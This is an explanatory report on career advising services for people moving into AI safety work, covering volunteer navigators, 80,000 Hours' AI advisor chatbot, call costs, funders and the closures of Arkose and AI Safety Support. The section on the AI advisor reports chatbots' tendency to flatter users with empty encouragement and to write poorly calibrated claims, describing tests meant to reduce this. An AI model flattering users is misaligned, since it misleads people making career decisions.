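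Arkose had a team of three when Vael Gates announced its calls. Zach Thomas and Audra Zook worked in operations, so Gates was presumably the only adviser. Arkose advised 311 people over about 18 months, or roughly four a week, compared with the 10 to 12 calls a week expected of each adviser at 80,000 Hours. However, Arkose had to find most of its advisees by email and also maintained public lists of papers, grants and jobs. Three people couldn't know all of machine learning, and Gates asked people with the right expertise to review Arkose's materials, for free or for pay.

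A service this small depends heavily on its founder, but Arkose survived Gates's departure as executive director. It had held 161 calls when it announced that Victoria Brook would take over, and it went on to hold about as many again. Gates became head of community at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, and stayed on as Arkose's president in an advisory role. A commenter under the announcement, apparently Gates, wrote that it had been hard to find someone as skilled as Brook to lead the outreach to researchers. The calls required someone who could talk to professors about their work, and few such people were looking for a job at a new charity.

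### Volunteer navigators

In its 2025 call for volunteers, AI Safety Quest asked people to commit for six months, with at least three hours of work and one to four calls a week. It offered training in peer advising and in how the field is organised, and invited anyone who was unsure to an information session. Volunteers had to be good listeners, keen to keep learning about the field, and comfortable with scheduling tools and simple record-keeping. The only experience it described as helpful was having gone through a difficult career change or period of retraining.

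A recent career changer knows things that senior people may have forgotten, such as which introductory courses overlap, how long a first project takes alongside a full-time job, and how it feels to hear nothing after ten applications. Callers may find it easier to admit confusion to someone who was confused a year ago.

Navigators get much less practice than paid advisers. In six months, a volunteer who takes one call a week holds 26 calls, and one who takes four a week holds 104. A full-time adviser at 80,000 Hours reaches 26 in the third week and 104 in about two months. If volunteers stay only the six-month minimum, AI Safety Quest has to train a new group every six months to replace them, and many will leave just as they become good at advising.

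AI Safety Quest doesn't appear to publish how many navigators it has. In March 2026, *Volunteer projects*, a list on AISafety.com, showed that it was looking for a volunteer recruiter, a webmaster and a social media manager. This suggests that the group was small and short of people for other work as well as the calls. Chris Lonsberry, one of its organisers, works as an IT consultant. On his forum profile, he asks for mentoring to become a better coach and for advice on running an organisation that relies on volunteers for its main work.

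Suppose a nurse has finished one introductory course and wonders whether to take another. A well-informed navigator can say that a second would add little, suggest a small group project instead, and find others in the same city who are interested in AI safety. If the nurse asks whether to give up a permanent job for a six-month fellowship, the answer depends on how many fellows later find work and how easily the nurse could return. A navigator who hasn't checked these things should say so and suggest an adviser at Successif or Probably Good.

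Navigators should hand over when a mistake could make the caller lose a job or a lot of money, or when the answer depends on facts they haven't verified about one employer, funder or country. They should also hand over questions about the merit of a research idea, and they should not try to treat a caller who is in distress.

AISafety.com's *Advisors* directory lists some specialists who could take such questions. As of March 2026, Pip Foweraker helped with grant administration and tax, Katalina Hernandez with European law on AI and data protection, and an adviser known as Gurkenglas with mathematics, coding and alignment research. Søren Elverlin, who has ten years in the field, offered to talk to people with unusual backgrounds.

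A handover can also fail if the caller has to start over. The navigator can prevent this by helping the caller write down their question in two or three sentences. 80,000 Hours may turn the caller down, so the navigator should also give them a second contact.

### 80,000 Hours' AI advisor

80,000 Hours at first opposed building a chatbot. In a public Q&A, its staff said that bad advice and invented facts could harm its reputation, and that there was little to gain. Anyone could already ask ChatGPT to act as an adviser, and then it would be clearer that 80,000 Hours hadn't approved the answers. By mid-2025 it had changed its mind. It reported that its one-on-one team had hired a specialist in AI systems, whose possible projects included a chatbot to help people prepare for calls. Late that year it launched a trial version for that purpose, called AdvisorBot, according to its *Half-year update*.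 By September 2026 the chatbot was open to everyone without an application.

*AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) describes 80,000 Hours' AI advisor. It runs on Claude Fable, a model made by Anthropic, and can search 80,000 Hours' job board, including obscure vacancies that a human advisor might not know about. It offers a career quiz, stores information about the user between conversations and can send emails unprompted, for example about a deadline. Users can upload a CV to get advice and job suggestions that fit their experience. If they agree, what they tell the advisor is also added to the database that 80,000 Hours' headhunters search, which gives the headhunters more information than a LinkedIn profile would.

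80,000 Hours hasn't trained the model further on career advice. JP Addison, who wrote the post, says Anthropic doesn't allow this for Fable, and that the best general models do better at such complicated tasks than weaker models with extra training. The advisor also doesn't automatically fetch relevant 80,000 Hours articles for each question. Anthropic had already trained the model on much of 80,000 Hours' writing, and 80,000 Hours instructs the model to search for content when details matter or the information needs to be recent.

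Users gave the advisor an average of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 ratings. The request for a rating appears after the advisor's fourth message, so people who gave up earlier aren't counted. Those who stayed rated it mid-conversation, before they could know whether the advice was good. The ratings show that many people like using it, but not whether it changes careers for the better. Nobody outside 80,000 Hours appears to have published an evaluation.

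80,000 Hours' own test checks whether the model flatters users. The simulated users say, correctly, that a particular job is too much of a stretch for them right now, and the model passes if it doesn't offer empty encouragement. Chatbots tend to please users, and Addison considers the work on reducing flattery the advisor's main advantage over using Claude directly. He doesn't say how often the advisor passes. The opposite mistake also needs a test, because many of the people 80,000 Hours' human advisors spoke to underrated themselves. A model adjusted to accept justified pessimism might also accept unjustified pessimism, and the user would give up on a job they could have got.

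Addison has also seen the advisor write things that were "poorly calibrated", meaning more or less confident than they should have been. He calls it experimental and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. It will help a user find a job in animal welfare if asked, but it raises AI safety if the user asks which problem to work on. A human advisor at 80,000 Hours would probably do the same.

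The advisor also runs on a model from Anthropic, and many of its users might want to work there or might think nobody should. There is no evidence that this biases its answers. Still, a user deciding whether to join Anthropic has good reason to ask at least one person as well.

In September 2026, 80,000 Hours showed the notice "Admins may review conversations" under the chat window. Reviews let staff find errors, but they also mean that someone at 80,000 Hours may read what users write about their health, employer or colleagues. Users are safer leaving out such details until they have checked the privacy policy.

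None of the other advising services seems to offer its own AI adviser. The nearest equivalent is a chatbot that answers questions about AI safety rather than careers. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has a volunteer team that built and maintains it. The chatbot grew out of an earlier project that used a dataset of alignment research, and that dataset needed a maintainer in March 2026.

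### Who sees a human

In September 2026, 80,000 Hours put its AI advisor at the top of its advising page, above the human advisers. By late November the human advisers came first, and 80,000 Hours suggested the AI advisor to people who wanted help immediately or were wondering whether to apply. It had also replaced the page's example conversation with a biology graduate who didn't know what to do next with one involving someone who had managed software teams for ten years.

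80,000 Hours added its preference for experienced advisees in the same period. The chatbot may have made this easier, because students and others who don't get a call can now use it instead. One user who had been turned down for a call was glad that the chatbot made 80,000 Hours' approach available to more people. But software can also decide applications without human review, so someone could be refused a call and then get careers advice from the chatbot without anyone at 80,000 Hours reading what they wrote.

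The chatbot might eventually help decide who gets a call. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' *AI uplift for careers* suggested using what it learns about people to decide how the human advisers spend their time, since an application form contains so little. The reply was that this was basically right, "though there are complications". A chatbot can ask follow-up questions, so it might find out that a modest applicant has run a department, which a ten-minute form could miss. But users who knew that the conversation could affect their chances of a call would treat it as an interview and hide the doubts they most needed to discuss. People who dislike chatbots would also be at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours could reduce both problems by asking users' permission before using their conversations and keeping the form as an alternative.

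Software may save less staff time than expected. In its review of the period to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that a version of its headhunting search built on a language model had cut the human work per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. A year later, its job advertisement for a headhunter still listed 2–5 hours per search, even though AI did much of the searching. Staff may be doing more in the same hours, or the five-minute searches may not have been good enough.

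### How advice goes out of date and how mistakes come to light

Someone who needs money to retrain might ask about the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2026. AISafety.com's March list of funders showed the fund as open, but it has since closed.

80,000 Hours expects its paid advisers to keep up with the field through their own reading and through relationships with specialists and hiring managers, and gives them a £5,000 annual budget for self-development. They also learn from the job board and headhunting teams. Their knowledge is most likely to be out of date in areas where they have no contacts and few advisees.

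A volunteer with three hours a week depends much more on what other people have written. AI Safety Quest's navigators share AISafety.com more than any other resource, so an error on that site can spread to many calls. The caller is unlikely to notice, because newcomers don't know what has changed. Checking the funder's own page takes two minutes and would have caught this one.

The AI advisor can search, so it may well find that the fund has closed. It is more likely to be wrong if it answers from its training data without searching, because that data may include years of advice to apply there. The answer would be equally fluent either way, but users can ask which page it relied on and the page's date.

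Bad advising calls are harder to identify than outdated information. 80,000 Hours relies partly on advisers to report their own bad calls, but advisers can't report mistakes they didn't notice, such as agreeing on a plan without realizing the advisee had already ruled it out. At AI Safety Quest, a caller who got poor advice may not come back, and the navigator who gave it may have left by the time the caller has lost six months following it.

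The chatbot leaves a complete written record, so any single conversation is easier to check than a call. But there are far more conversations than staff could read, and Addison admits that quality control is hard. A fault in the instructions or the model can also affect every user in the same way, while five human advisers tend to make different mistakes. Someone who doubts the AI advisor's answer and asks Claude the same question is therefore likely to get the same mistake, so a human or another company's model would be a better check.

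## What the services cost and who pays for them

The calls are free for advisees. Donors cover the cost because they care about what advisees may later do for other people. Most of the money comes from one grantmaker, and AI Safety Support and Arkose both closed while looking for more funding.

### Why the calls are free

A private career coach charges the person who benefits, but donors to AI safety advising hope the public will benefit most, and the advisee may well earn less after changing jobs. A fee would put off people who expect a pay cut and keep those who hope for a better salary, roughly the opposite of what donors want. It would also have made Arkose's work impossible, because a professor who accepted an emailed invitation out of curiosity would have been unlikely to pay for the call.

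Some donors think the calls are good value. Longview, a grantmaker, has funded 80,000 Hours because it judged the organisation highly cost-effective, according to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities but doesn't evaluate charities itself.

Former advisees sometimes make small donations in thanks, but these can't support a team of advisers. When 80,000 Hours sought money on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda made a small donation. He wrote that several advising calls had helped push him into the field, but that his money would do more good at smaller organisations. Other donors also described their gifts as tokens of thanks.

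Large donors are mainly paying for career changes. Open Philanthropy (2017), now called Coefficient Giving, listed its first grant to 80,000 Hours among those meant to expand the effective altruism community. The grant was to pay for new staff, higher salaries and more marketing. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) counts career changes and changes of career plan among the main results of the career programmes it supports. In its first open call for such programmes, also in 2026, the grantmaker judged career advising programmes linked to effective altruism by how many moves into high-impact work they could bring about for their budget.

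From that call, Coefficient Giving estimated an average social return of about $5,500 for every dollar. The average covers fellowships, incubators and competitions as well as advising, so the return on advising alone may differ. Coefficient Giving calls the estimates early and uncertain. Any estimate of this kind depends heavily on how much to value different types of career shift, which Coefficient Giving still lists as an open question.

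### What a call costs at 80,000 Hours

The simplest estimate of the cost of a call counts only the adviser's salary. In its 2026 advertisement, 80,000 Hours offered £105,000 to £125,000 in London for 10 to 12 calls a week. An adviser who works 44 weeks a year, allowing for holidays and some other absences, holds 440 to 528 calls. The salary cost per call therefore ranges from £199 (£105,000 over 528 calls) to £284 (£125,000 over 440 calls). The same calculation gives $284 to $409 in Washington and $322 to $466 in San Francisco.

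These figures leave out two staff allowances, for mental health and self-development, which could add up to £10,000 a year, or about £20 a call. They also leave out pension contributions, medical insurance, the office, and the work of managing advisers and handling applications. According to its review of the period to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, or about 14%. In 2020 it held one call for every three applications. Its overall totals of applications and calls suggest a share of 30%.

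80,000 Hours doesn't publish a budget for advising alone. Its *Financial accounts* (2025) gives total spending of $10.38 million in 2024 and a budget of $10.43 million for 2025. Dividing the 2024 total by that year's calls gives about $7,900 a call, which is far above the cost of the advising itself because the total also paid for the website, the podcast, the job board, headhunting and $2.83 million of marketing.

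A better estimate starts from the number of staff. In 2022 the advising programme had the equivalent of 5.3 full-time staff and held 1,423 calls, or about 268 per person. In 2024 the organisation spent $4.69 million on 31 staff, about $151,000 each, or about $560 a call. With contractors, offices, travel and other running costs, but not marketing, spending was about $241,000 per person, or $900 a call. Including advising's share of marketing raises this to about $1,250 a call. These estimates combine staffing from 2022 with costs from 2024, so they could easily be off by a few hundred dollars a call.

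A call costs $900, so advising can be worth funding even if only a few calls make a large difference. If, to take an invented example, one call in 50 leads to a career change that would not otherwise have happened, each change costs $45,000, less than a third of a year's staff cost for one person at 80,000 Hours. If the rate is one in 500, each change costs $450,000 and advising is much harder to justify.

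More money wouldn't necessarily lead to more calls. In mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said that it wasn't fundraising and that staffing was the main limit on the growth of its advising, which was one reason it was exploring automation and becoming more selective about applicants. It had already cut calls by about 20% by accepting fewer people. Arkose, by contrast, closed that summer with advisers and experts available but no money.

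### Costs at the other services

Arkose's last funding appeal is the best basis for comparing its costs with those of 80,000 Hours. Arkose asked for $200,000, which together with its remaining funds would pay for a year of work and between 300 and 800 calls. That is $250 to $667 a call, plus whatever share of the remaining funds it would have used. Even 300 calls would have been more than its earlier pace of about 207 a year. At that pace, $200,000 would have come to nearly $1,000 a call, close to the $900 estimate for 80,000 Hours. Arkose spent its money finding researchers who had never applied, while 80,000 Hours spent its money screening applicants.

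In 2024, Successif received a two-year grant of $1,149,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Successif career advising 2024* (2024). That is $574,500 a year, but Successif doesn't appear to publish yearly session totals. To reach $900 a session, it would have to hold about 640 sessions a year, more than the 400 or so it had reported in total by mid-2025. This doesn't show that Successif is inefficient, because its staff also research jobs, run training and read application materials, and a person who gets help over months may need fewer courses or make fewer failed applications. The cost of each completed move into AI safety would be a better way for donors to compare it with 80,000 Hours.

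*EA organisations budget size* gives an outside estimate of about $0.5 million for Probably Good's 2024 budget. The estimate may be far off, since the same list puts 80,000 Hours at $15.5 million without marketing, 50% more than 80,000 Hours actually spent with marketing included. Probably Good has grown since, and hasn't published a number of calls that could be compared with its budget.

AI Safety Quest's donation page shows $5,100 raised, with a next milestone of $7,500. The amount raised would pay for five or six calls at 80,000 Hours, at $900 each. The money goes further at AI Safety Quest because volunteers give the advice. Each volunteer gives at least three hours a week and takes one to four calls, so at the three-hour minimum a call takes 45 minutes to three hours of their time. At $30 an hour, the rate Successif offered the contractor who scores its applications, that time is worth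 about $23 to $90. AI Safety Quest's calls are shorter, and its volunteers mostly aren't experts, so the lower cost doesn't make the calls better value for someone with a difficult decision.

| Service | Money | Calls or sessions | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, salary only | £105,000–125,000 per London adviser | 440–528 a year | £199–284 |
| 80,000 Hours, with running costs | About $241,000 per staff member | About 268 a year | About $900 |
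| Arkose, plan for one more year | $200,000 plus remaining funds | 300–800 | More than $250–667 |
| Successif | $574,500 a year from its 2024 grant | No yearly total | Unknown |
| Probably Good | About $0.5 million in 2024, an outside estimate | No total | Unknown |
| AI Safety Quest | $5,100 in donations | 1–4 a week per volunteer | $23–90 of volunteer time |

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for most of the work. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It listed 13 grants to 80,000 Hours between 2017 and 2025, worth about $39.4 million in total. Four of them, totaling $10.6 million, were for marketing. The most recent, for $2.7 million, was meant partly to bring more people to the advising service, according to *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025), a grant record from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's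 foundation.

80,000 Hours' *Our donors* (2026) puts total donations up to January 2026 at about £45 million. The 13 grants come to about two-thirds of that, assuming a rate of $1.30 to the pound. The other donors named on the page have each given less than £1 million. They include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and 80,000 Hours staff who gave up part of their salaries. 80,000 Hours says it has never promoted a company in exchange for a donation.

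| Service | Funder | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Open Philanthropy | About $39.4 million in 13 grants, for the whole organisation | 2017–2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | EA Infrastructure Fund | £400,000–1 million in total | 2019–2020 |
| 80,000 Hours | Jaan Tallinn | £100,000–400,000 in total | Several years, latest 2024 |
| 80,000 Hours | Long-Term Future Fund | £100,000–400,000 | 2018 |
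| Successif | Open Philanthropy | $778,570 in two grants | From 2023 |
| Successif | Open Philanthropy | $1,149,000 over two years | 2024 |
| Probably Good | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 | By July 2022 |
| Probably Good | Coefficient Giving | Not stated | Late 2024 |
| Arkose | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not stated | Before June 2025 |
| AI Safety Support | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $200,000 | 2021 |
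| AI Safety Support | Long-Term Future Fund | $25,000 | July 2021 |
| AI Safety Support | Future Fund | $200,000 | 2022 |
| AI Safety Quest | Individual donors | $5,100 | Late 2026 |

The figures for Successif's first two grants come from Open Philanthropy, and the figure for Probably Good's early funding comes from the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The table leaves out a $227,000 grant to Successif in June 2025, which paid for a programme that helps AI safety organisations improve their management (Good Ventures, *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting*, 2025).

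Probably Good says its late-2024 grant was "ambitious" and meant for growth. Over roughly the next year and a half, it counted more than 85 people whom it had helped move into impactful careers, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. The count covers all its programmes and several causes, not just AI safety.

In *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers program*, Basnak and Snowden (March 2025) wrote that their programme was the largest funder of most of its grantees, and that most of these would probably have to shrink or close without it. The programme funds Probably Good and High Impact Professionals, among others, while a separate one funds 80,000 Hours and Successif. Basnak and Snowden expected to spend about 65% of their future budget on renewing existing grants. This left about $3.5 million a year for new ones, but they had already found more than $10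 million of promising projects. They also thought that career services could raise some money from people who had used them, but probably not much from donors outside effective altruism. Organisations that raise money for charities find other funding more easily, so the programme generally pays no more than half the budget of established ones.

In 2026 the programme had nearly three times its usual funds, and it awarded $13.1 million to 28 organisations through its careers call, instead of the $5 million it had planned. But 474 organisations had applied, about 17 for every grant. Coefficient Giving had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications. The grants covered several causes, global health most heavily, so only part of the increase is available to AI safety services.

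### How AI Safety Support ran out of money

AI Safety Support had little funding even before it lost a major funder. EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* (2024) lists $425,000 in grants as of July 2022. Nearly half came from the Future Fund, a grantmaker set up with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so AI Safety Support could not get more money from the fund.

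AI Safety Support applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported it before. Hepburn, who co-founded AI Safety Support, later wrote that the organization's money ran out before the fund decided. During the wait, he spoke to an individual who could have funded it for a whole year. This person hesitated mainly because the fund had not yet decided. They assumed that the fund had plenty of money and had found something wrong with AI Safety Support.

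The Long-Term Future Fund was itself short of money in 2023. According to its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), it had spent about $1 million a month that spring and had $992,870 left on 3 July, enough for about a month. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in 2023, while the money available for this kind of work had fallen. The fund had therefore put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that were good enough to fund, and hoped to make several of them once it had raised more.

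On 30 July 2023 Hepburn announced that AI Safety Support was on an indefinite pause. A few days later he learned why the fund's decision was late. He reasoned that the fund would already have rejected the application if it had thought AI Safety Support too weak. He could have told the individual donor this, and the donor might then have paid for the year, leaving the fund with one fewer project to support. The report doesn't say which applications were on hold, so his reasoning is plausible but unconfirmed.

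Asked about the causes, Hepburn named both burnout and lack of money. By the time of the announcement he wasn't looking for donations, because even with full funding he would not have wanted to be in charge for the next round of fundraising. One commenter believed the cause was entirely money, and added that an organisation can't easily start again once its unpaid staff have found other work. The two accounts are compatible, because months of waiting for a funder's answer are tiring. A founder who is tired of fundraising needs a longer grant or someone else to raise the money.

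The fund reported a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, though a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Another applicant wrote that they had applied at the end of April 2023 and that their two emails over the following months went unanswered. A fund manager apologised for the long delay and the missed emails, and said the applicant should by then have received an explanation. The fund doesn't appear to have explained why it didn't tell applicants about the hold when it began.

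### How Arkose closed

In its last year, Arkose applied to every major funder of AI safety field-building and to several smaller ones. In spring 2025 it appealed to the public, saying it would have to close within weeks. It wrote that several funders had said it fell just short of their bar.

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund described comparing an application with a grant that was only just worth making. In an invented case where such a grant costs $50,000, Arkose's request for $200,000 would have to do more good than four of them. A service just below a funder's bar might get over it by asking for less, showing better results or waiting until the funder has more money. Arkose's later closing notice says it had little or no feedback, so it had no way to tell which of these would help.

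Arkose would take donations only if they added up to enough to keep it going. It first asked people to email how much they could give, then set a $200,000 minimum on its Manifund page. If donations fell short, every donor would get their money back. One person offered $8,000 if the total came close to the minimum. Arkose later withdrew its funding request.

The appeal gave donors some idea of what they would lose. By Arkose's own assessment, 46% of the researchers who came to a call after an email had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Advisees who came by other routes, including referrals from 80,000 Hours, mostly knew more. Of the advisees whose location Arkose had recorded, nine in ten were in the United States, Britain or Europe. The appeal also cited an encouraging survey of advisees, though only about half had answered. For privacy reasons,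 Arkose offered its fuller analysis, with summaries of good and bad calls, only to people who asked, and small donors with little time probably would not have done so.

Arkose announced in June 2025 that it was closing. It had little money left and chose to stop rather than change its work drastically in the hope of pleasing funders. No funder seems to have explained its decision publicly, so Arkose's guess about its outreach emails remains unconfirmed. One commenter accepted that funders have good reasons not to explain every rejection, but thought it a shame that outsiders knew so little about this one. Victoria Brook, who had run Arkose, joined 80,000 Hours to analyse which of its programmes work.

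### Lessons for services and funders

A service can apply for funding earlier. Suppose it spends $20,000 a month and a funder may take four months to reply. If the funder says no, a second application may take another four months, and closing with proper notice for staff and new contacts for advisees takes two more. To cover all of this, the service would need to apply while it still has ten months' money, or $200,000. Few new services have that much, so a two-year grant like Successif's is worth more to them than the same amount paid in two yearly grants, each with its own application.

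80,000 Hours spent $4.1 million more than it received in 2021 and 2022. It covered the gap with reserves from 2019 and 2020, when it received $6.9 million more than it spent. Its main donor presumably had some confidence that the money would not sit idle. A small service can't usually persuade a funder to pay so far ahead, but it can ask for a few months of shutdown costs as part of any grant.

Additional donors help a service less if their money comes from the same place or they wait for one another to decide. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so a service with grants from both depended on Open Philanthropy both directly and through the fund. The person who might have saved AI Safety Support had their own money but relied on the fund's judgement. A service can ask a hesitant donor whose decision they are waiting for, then ask that funder for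 a sentence it may share with the donor. Donors can also promise to give if others do. Manifund's refund rule makes such promises safe, but it works only if a few people offer large amounts early, and Arkose's largest public offer was $8,000.

A service that has waited past the usual time for a funding decision can also ask the funder whether its application is above the bar, and whether the delay has to do with the service or with the fund's own finances. Even a vague reply to the second question is a reason to look elsewhere at once. Hepburn thought better communication would be an easier way to improve things for applicants than faster decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund could probably have told applicants about delays in little time. If it had 30 applications on hold, an invented number, and spent ten minutes on each, this would have taken five hours.

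The fund has since closed. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers explains that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. The grants he liked best, such as those to individuals, had also caused the most legal difficulty for the charity that ran the fund. The old managers are to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a joint funding scheme. The rest is to go to the new Transformative AI Fund.

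Lightcone Commons would have suited AI Safety Support better in one respect, because its donors all decide in the same round and don't have to guess what another donor's silence means. Evaluators rank projects, each donor chooses which evaluators to trust, and donors who want to support the same project share its cost. Lightcone Commons expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already fund much of this field. A service that the evaluators rank low could also lose several donors at once.

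The manager who wrote the closing notice also says other funders are very interested in spending the billions of dollars that staff of AI companies may give away. A service that starts now may therefore raise money more easily than Arkose did, but it will still need to show what its calls achieve. Coefficient Giving found that applicants to its careers funding call varied widely in how they track results, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. Services that agree now on what counts as a career change, and record it for everyone they advise, would be able to show funders their results.

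## Choosing a service and judging whether it helped

Donors pay for the calls, so applicants risk only a few hours and perhaps a discouraging email. The harder questions are which service takes people in their position and, afterwards, whether the call changed anything. These steps address both.

1. Write the decision in one sentence, with a date. An adviser can do little with "I want to work on AI safety" but can test "Should I take up a master's place by 15 January, or keep my job and apply for policy posts?"
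2. List the services that advise people with about your experience, and check whether any of them knows your country.
3. Apply to at least two of them in the same week.
4. Write three to five questions that a website couldn't answer, and put them in whatever form the service sends before the call.
5. Before the call, write down what you would do over the next month and the next year if nobody advised you, and how sure you are of each item.
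6. A month after the call, write the plan again without looking at the first version, then compare the two.

Advising calls take place by video, so location matters mainly for the advice. Salaries, work permits and the number of nearby employers vary by country, and an adviser in London may know nothing about them in Warsaw. Only two entries in *Advisors*, the March 2026 directory, describe a service with a national focus: Safe AI Germany and, for British government jobs, Impactful Government Careers. People elsewhere can ask a general service to introduce them to someone who has made the same move from their country.

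A refusal matters less to someone who has also applied to another service. If each service independently accepted one in three applicants of a certain kind, one application would give such an applicant a 33% chance of a call, two would give 56%, and three would give 70%. The real gain is smaller because the services look for some of the same things. If two advisers disagree, the advisee can ask each which fact would change their mind, and then check it.

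### What a good application contains

80,000 Hours mostly gives applicants a reading list as its tips for applying. It also urges them to think hard about how they could help with the problems they read about, and offers a scratchpad for notes, which stay on the applicant's own device. The notes aren't part of the application, but two or three lines from them are often the best material for it.

The application form for 80,000 Hours advising is short. In *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, a March 2025 discussion, the head of the advising team said the form had only two substantive questions: which problems the applicant thinks most pressing, and which careers they are considering. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours described it as a few questions about where applicants are and what they want to talk about. A good application therefore names a problem and says why the applicant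 chose it, lists two to four career options, and explains why choosing between them is difficult.

A specific application lets a reviewer see at once what an adviser would add, while "I'm passionate about AI safety and would love some guidance" could come from anyone. In an invented example, a hospital manager might write that she has run purchasing for six years and worries most about people using AI to make biological weapons, because a single success could kill millions. She might add that she is considering an operations job at a biosecurity charity or a move into government health security, but can't tell whether either would hire someone without a science degree.

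Jacob, an organiser of Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, wrote up lessons from more than 700 applications in 2026, which give some evidence from another selection round of what reviewers notice. Most near misses came from people who hadn't taken in the field's priorities, and the organisers decided to interview nearly everyone who stated those priorities clearly. Applicants did better when they explained step by step how a harm would come about than when they expressed general concern. Some repeated their CV when asked about their strengths, which didn't help. Evidence of commitment helped, even something as small as starting a Saturday reading group.

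Applications written by language models consistently did worse. Jacob thinks that these tools make applicants reason and sound alike, which makes a strong application more average. He also warns against guessing at the "correct" answers, which is hard to avoid while learning the field's priorities, as applicants are also advised to do. Applicants can probably best follow both pieces of advice by describing the priorities accurately and then saying where they disagree. Someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly can still show the openness that 80,000 Hours asks for by saying what evidence would change their mind.

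Lateral Workshop was choosing people for a programme, but an advising service may accept someone precisely because they are confused. Lateral Workshop's lessons are therefore more useful for applying to 80,000 Hours or Successif, which screen applicants, than to AI Safety Quest.

### A machine-learning engineer with ten years' experience

An engineer who builds recommendation systems for a retailer might be deciding whether to apply for safety engineering jobs now or first spend six months studying interpretability, which is research into how neural networks work internally.

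80,000 Hours and Successif both suit her in late 2026. 80,000 Hours is the better choice if she mainly needs information and an introduction, and Successif is better if she expects a long search and wants someone to check on her progress. At 80,000 Hours she should ask for an introduction to someone on a technical safety team.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, adviser Sudhanshu Kasewa answered a very similar question from a software engineer with 20 years' experience. He said he would be excited to see them apply that experience directly to a pressing problem, unless they had evidence that they needed new skills. The engineer in this example can get that evidence by applying for three or four jobs before the call. If she fails two work tests on the same topic, she knows what to study. If she gets interviews, the six months would probably have been a waste.

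Her questions for the adviser could include these:

- How many people with my background have you seen hired in the past year, and how long did it take them?
- Which teams need engineers who have never published research?
- What would I earn, and would I have to move?

The adviser may not know the answer to the first question, but even a rough one would help her judge the risk of leaving a secure job. If 80,000 Hours turns her down, she can go ahead with Successif or apply to High Impact Professionals, which runs a six-week online accelerator. Jacob's list of free advising services also includes SteadRise. For training, he names ARENA, a bootcamp in technical AI safety, and AI Security Bootcamp, a week-long course for security professionals. Finishing a project would be a good reason to apply to 80,000 Hours again.

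### A recent graduate new to the subject

For a biology graduate who learned about AI safety from a video this summer, "What should I do with my career?" is too big a question for a first advising call. He would get more from asking how to spend the next three months.

AI Safety Quest and Probably Good are the best places for newcomers to start, because both welcome beginners. Newcomers can also use 80,000 Hours' AI advisor right away. They can apply for a call with one of its human advisers too, but 80,000 Hours prefers people with experience, so they should read for a few weeks first.

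Someone entering AI safety should take some step into the field before an advising call, however small. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a service that gives similar calls to people who want to help animals. Its staff guessed that calls help most when people don't yet know much about effective altruism but are already keen and taking steps. They based this mostly on a small number of calls about animal advocacy rather than AI safety, but it makes sense. For example, someone who has spent two weekends on an introductory course and found the policy half far more interesting than the technical half gives the adviser something specific to discuss.

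A biologist entering AI safety could usefully ask an adviser which of two courses would teach him more, what the last few biologists the adviser spoke to did next, and which small project would let him find out soonest whether he likes the work. If the adviser suggests a master's degree, the biologist should ask what he could do for a month first to find out whether he needs one.

If 80,000 Hours turned him down at this stage, he would learn very little from it. Collective Action for Existential Safety, also listed in the March directory, advises people who want to contribute but don't know how. Magnify Mentoring would suit him if he comes from an underrepresented background and wants support over several months. He could also look at SPAR, a part-time remote research programme that includes biosecurity projects. Applications for its autumn round closed in August, but he can ask to be notified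 about the next one.

### A civil servant

The third case is a British official who has worked on transport regulation for eight years. Her department has offered her a temporary posting to a team that deals with AI, and she must answer within a month. She has also thought about leaving for a think tank.

She should contact Impactful Government Careers first. She should apply to 80,000 Hours the same day and put the deadline in the form, because a reply ordinarily takes two to three weeks. 80,000 Hours prefers people who can make a difference soon, which favours her if she accepts the posting. She could choose Carrick Flynn, the adviser with a background in law and policy, and should ask him directly whether she would do more good by staying in government. If she decides to leave, Successif can help her with a longer search.

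She might ask which of the two jobs would give her more influence over AI rules in the next two years, how easily people return to government from a think tank, and what outside researchers wish officials knew. She can discuss all of this without describing unpublished policy, but she should check her department's rules on outside jobs before letting anyone pass her name to an employer.

An official in Germany could start with Safe AI Germany instead. The American Horizon Institute runs workshops, career programmes and advising for people interested in AI policy. If 80,000 Hours turns down the British official, she should check whether her form said which decisions she can influence. Officials often give their grade and department but leave this out. She could ask for a re-review, or apply again once she has started the new job.

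### How to read the services' own figures

80,000 Hours tells people thinking of applying that 95% of advisees would recommend advising to a friend and that 76% reported changing their career plans to something with a higher impact. It published the same figures in November 2025, so they are at least a year old and predate its preference for experienced applicants. It introduced them with the words "Of the thousands of people we've advised" in November 2025 and again in its September 2026 version, but had dropped that phrase by late November 2026. 80,000 Hours did not state in any of the three versions when it asked people, what exactly it asked or how many of them answered.

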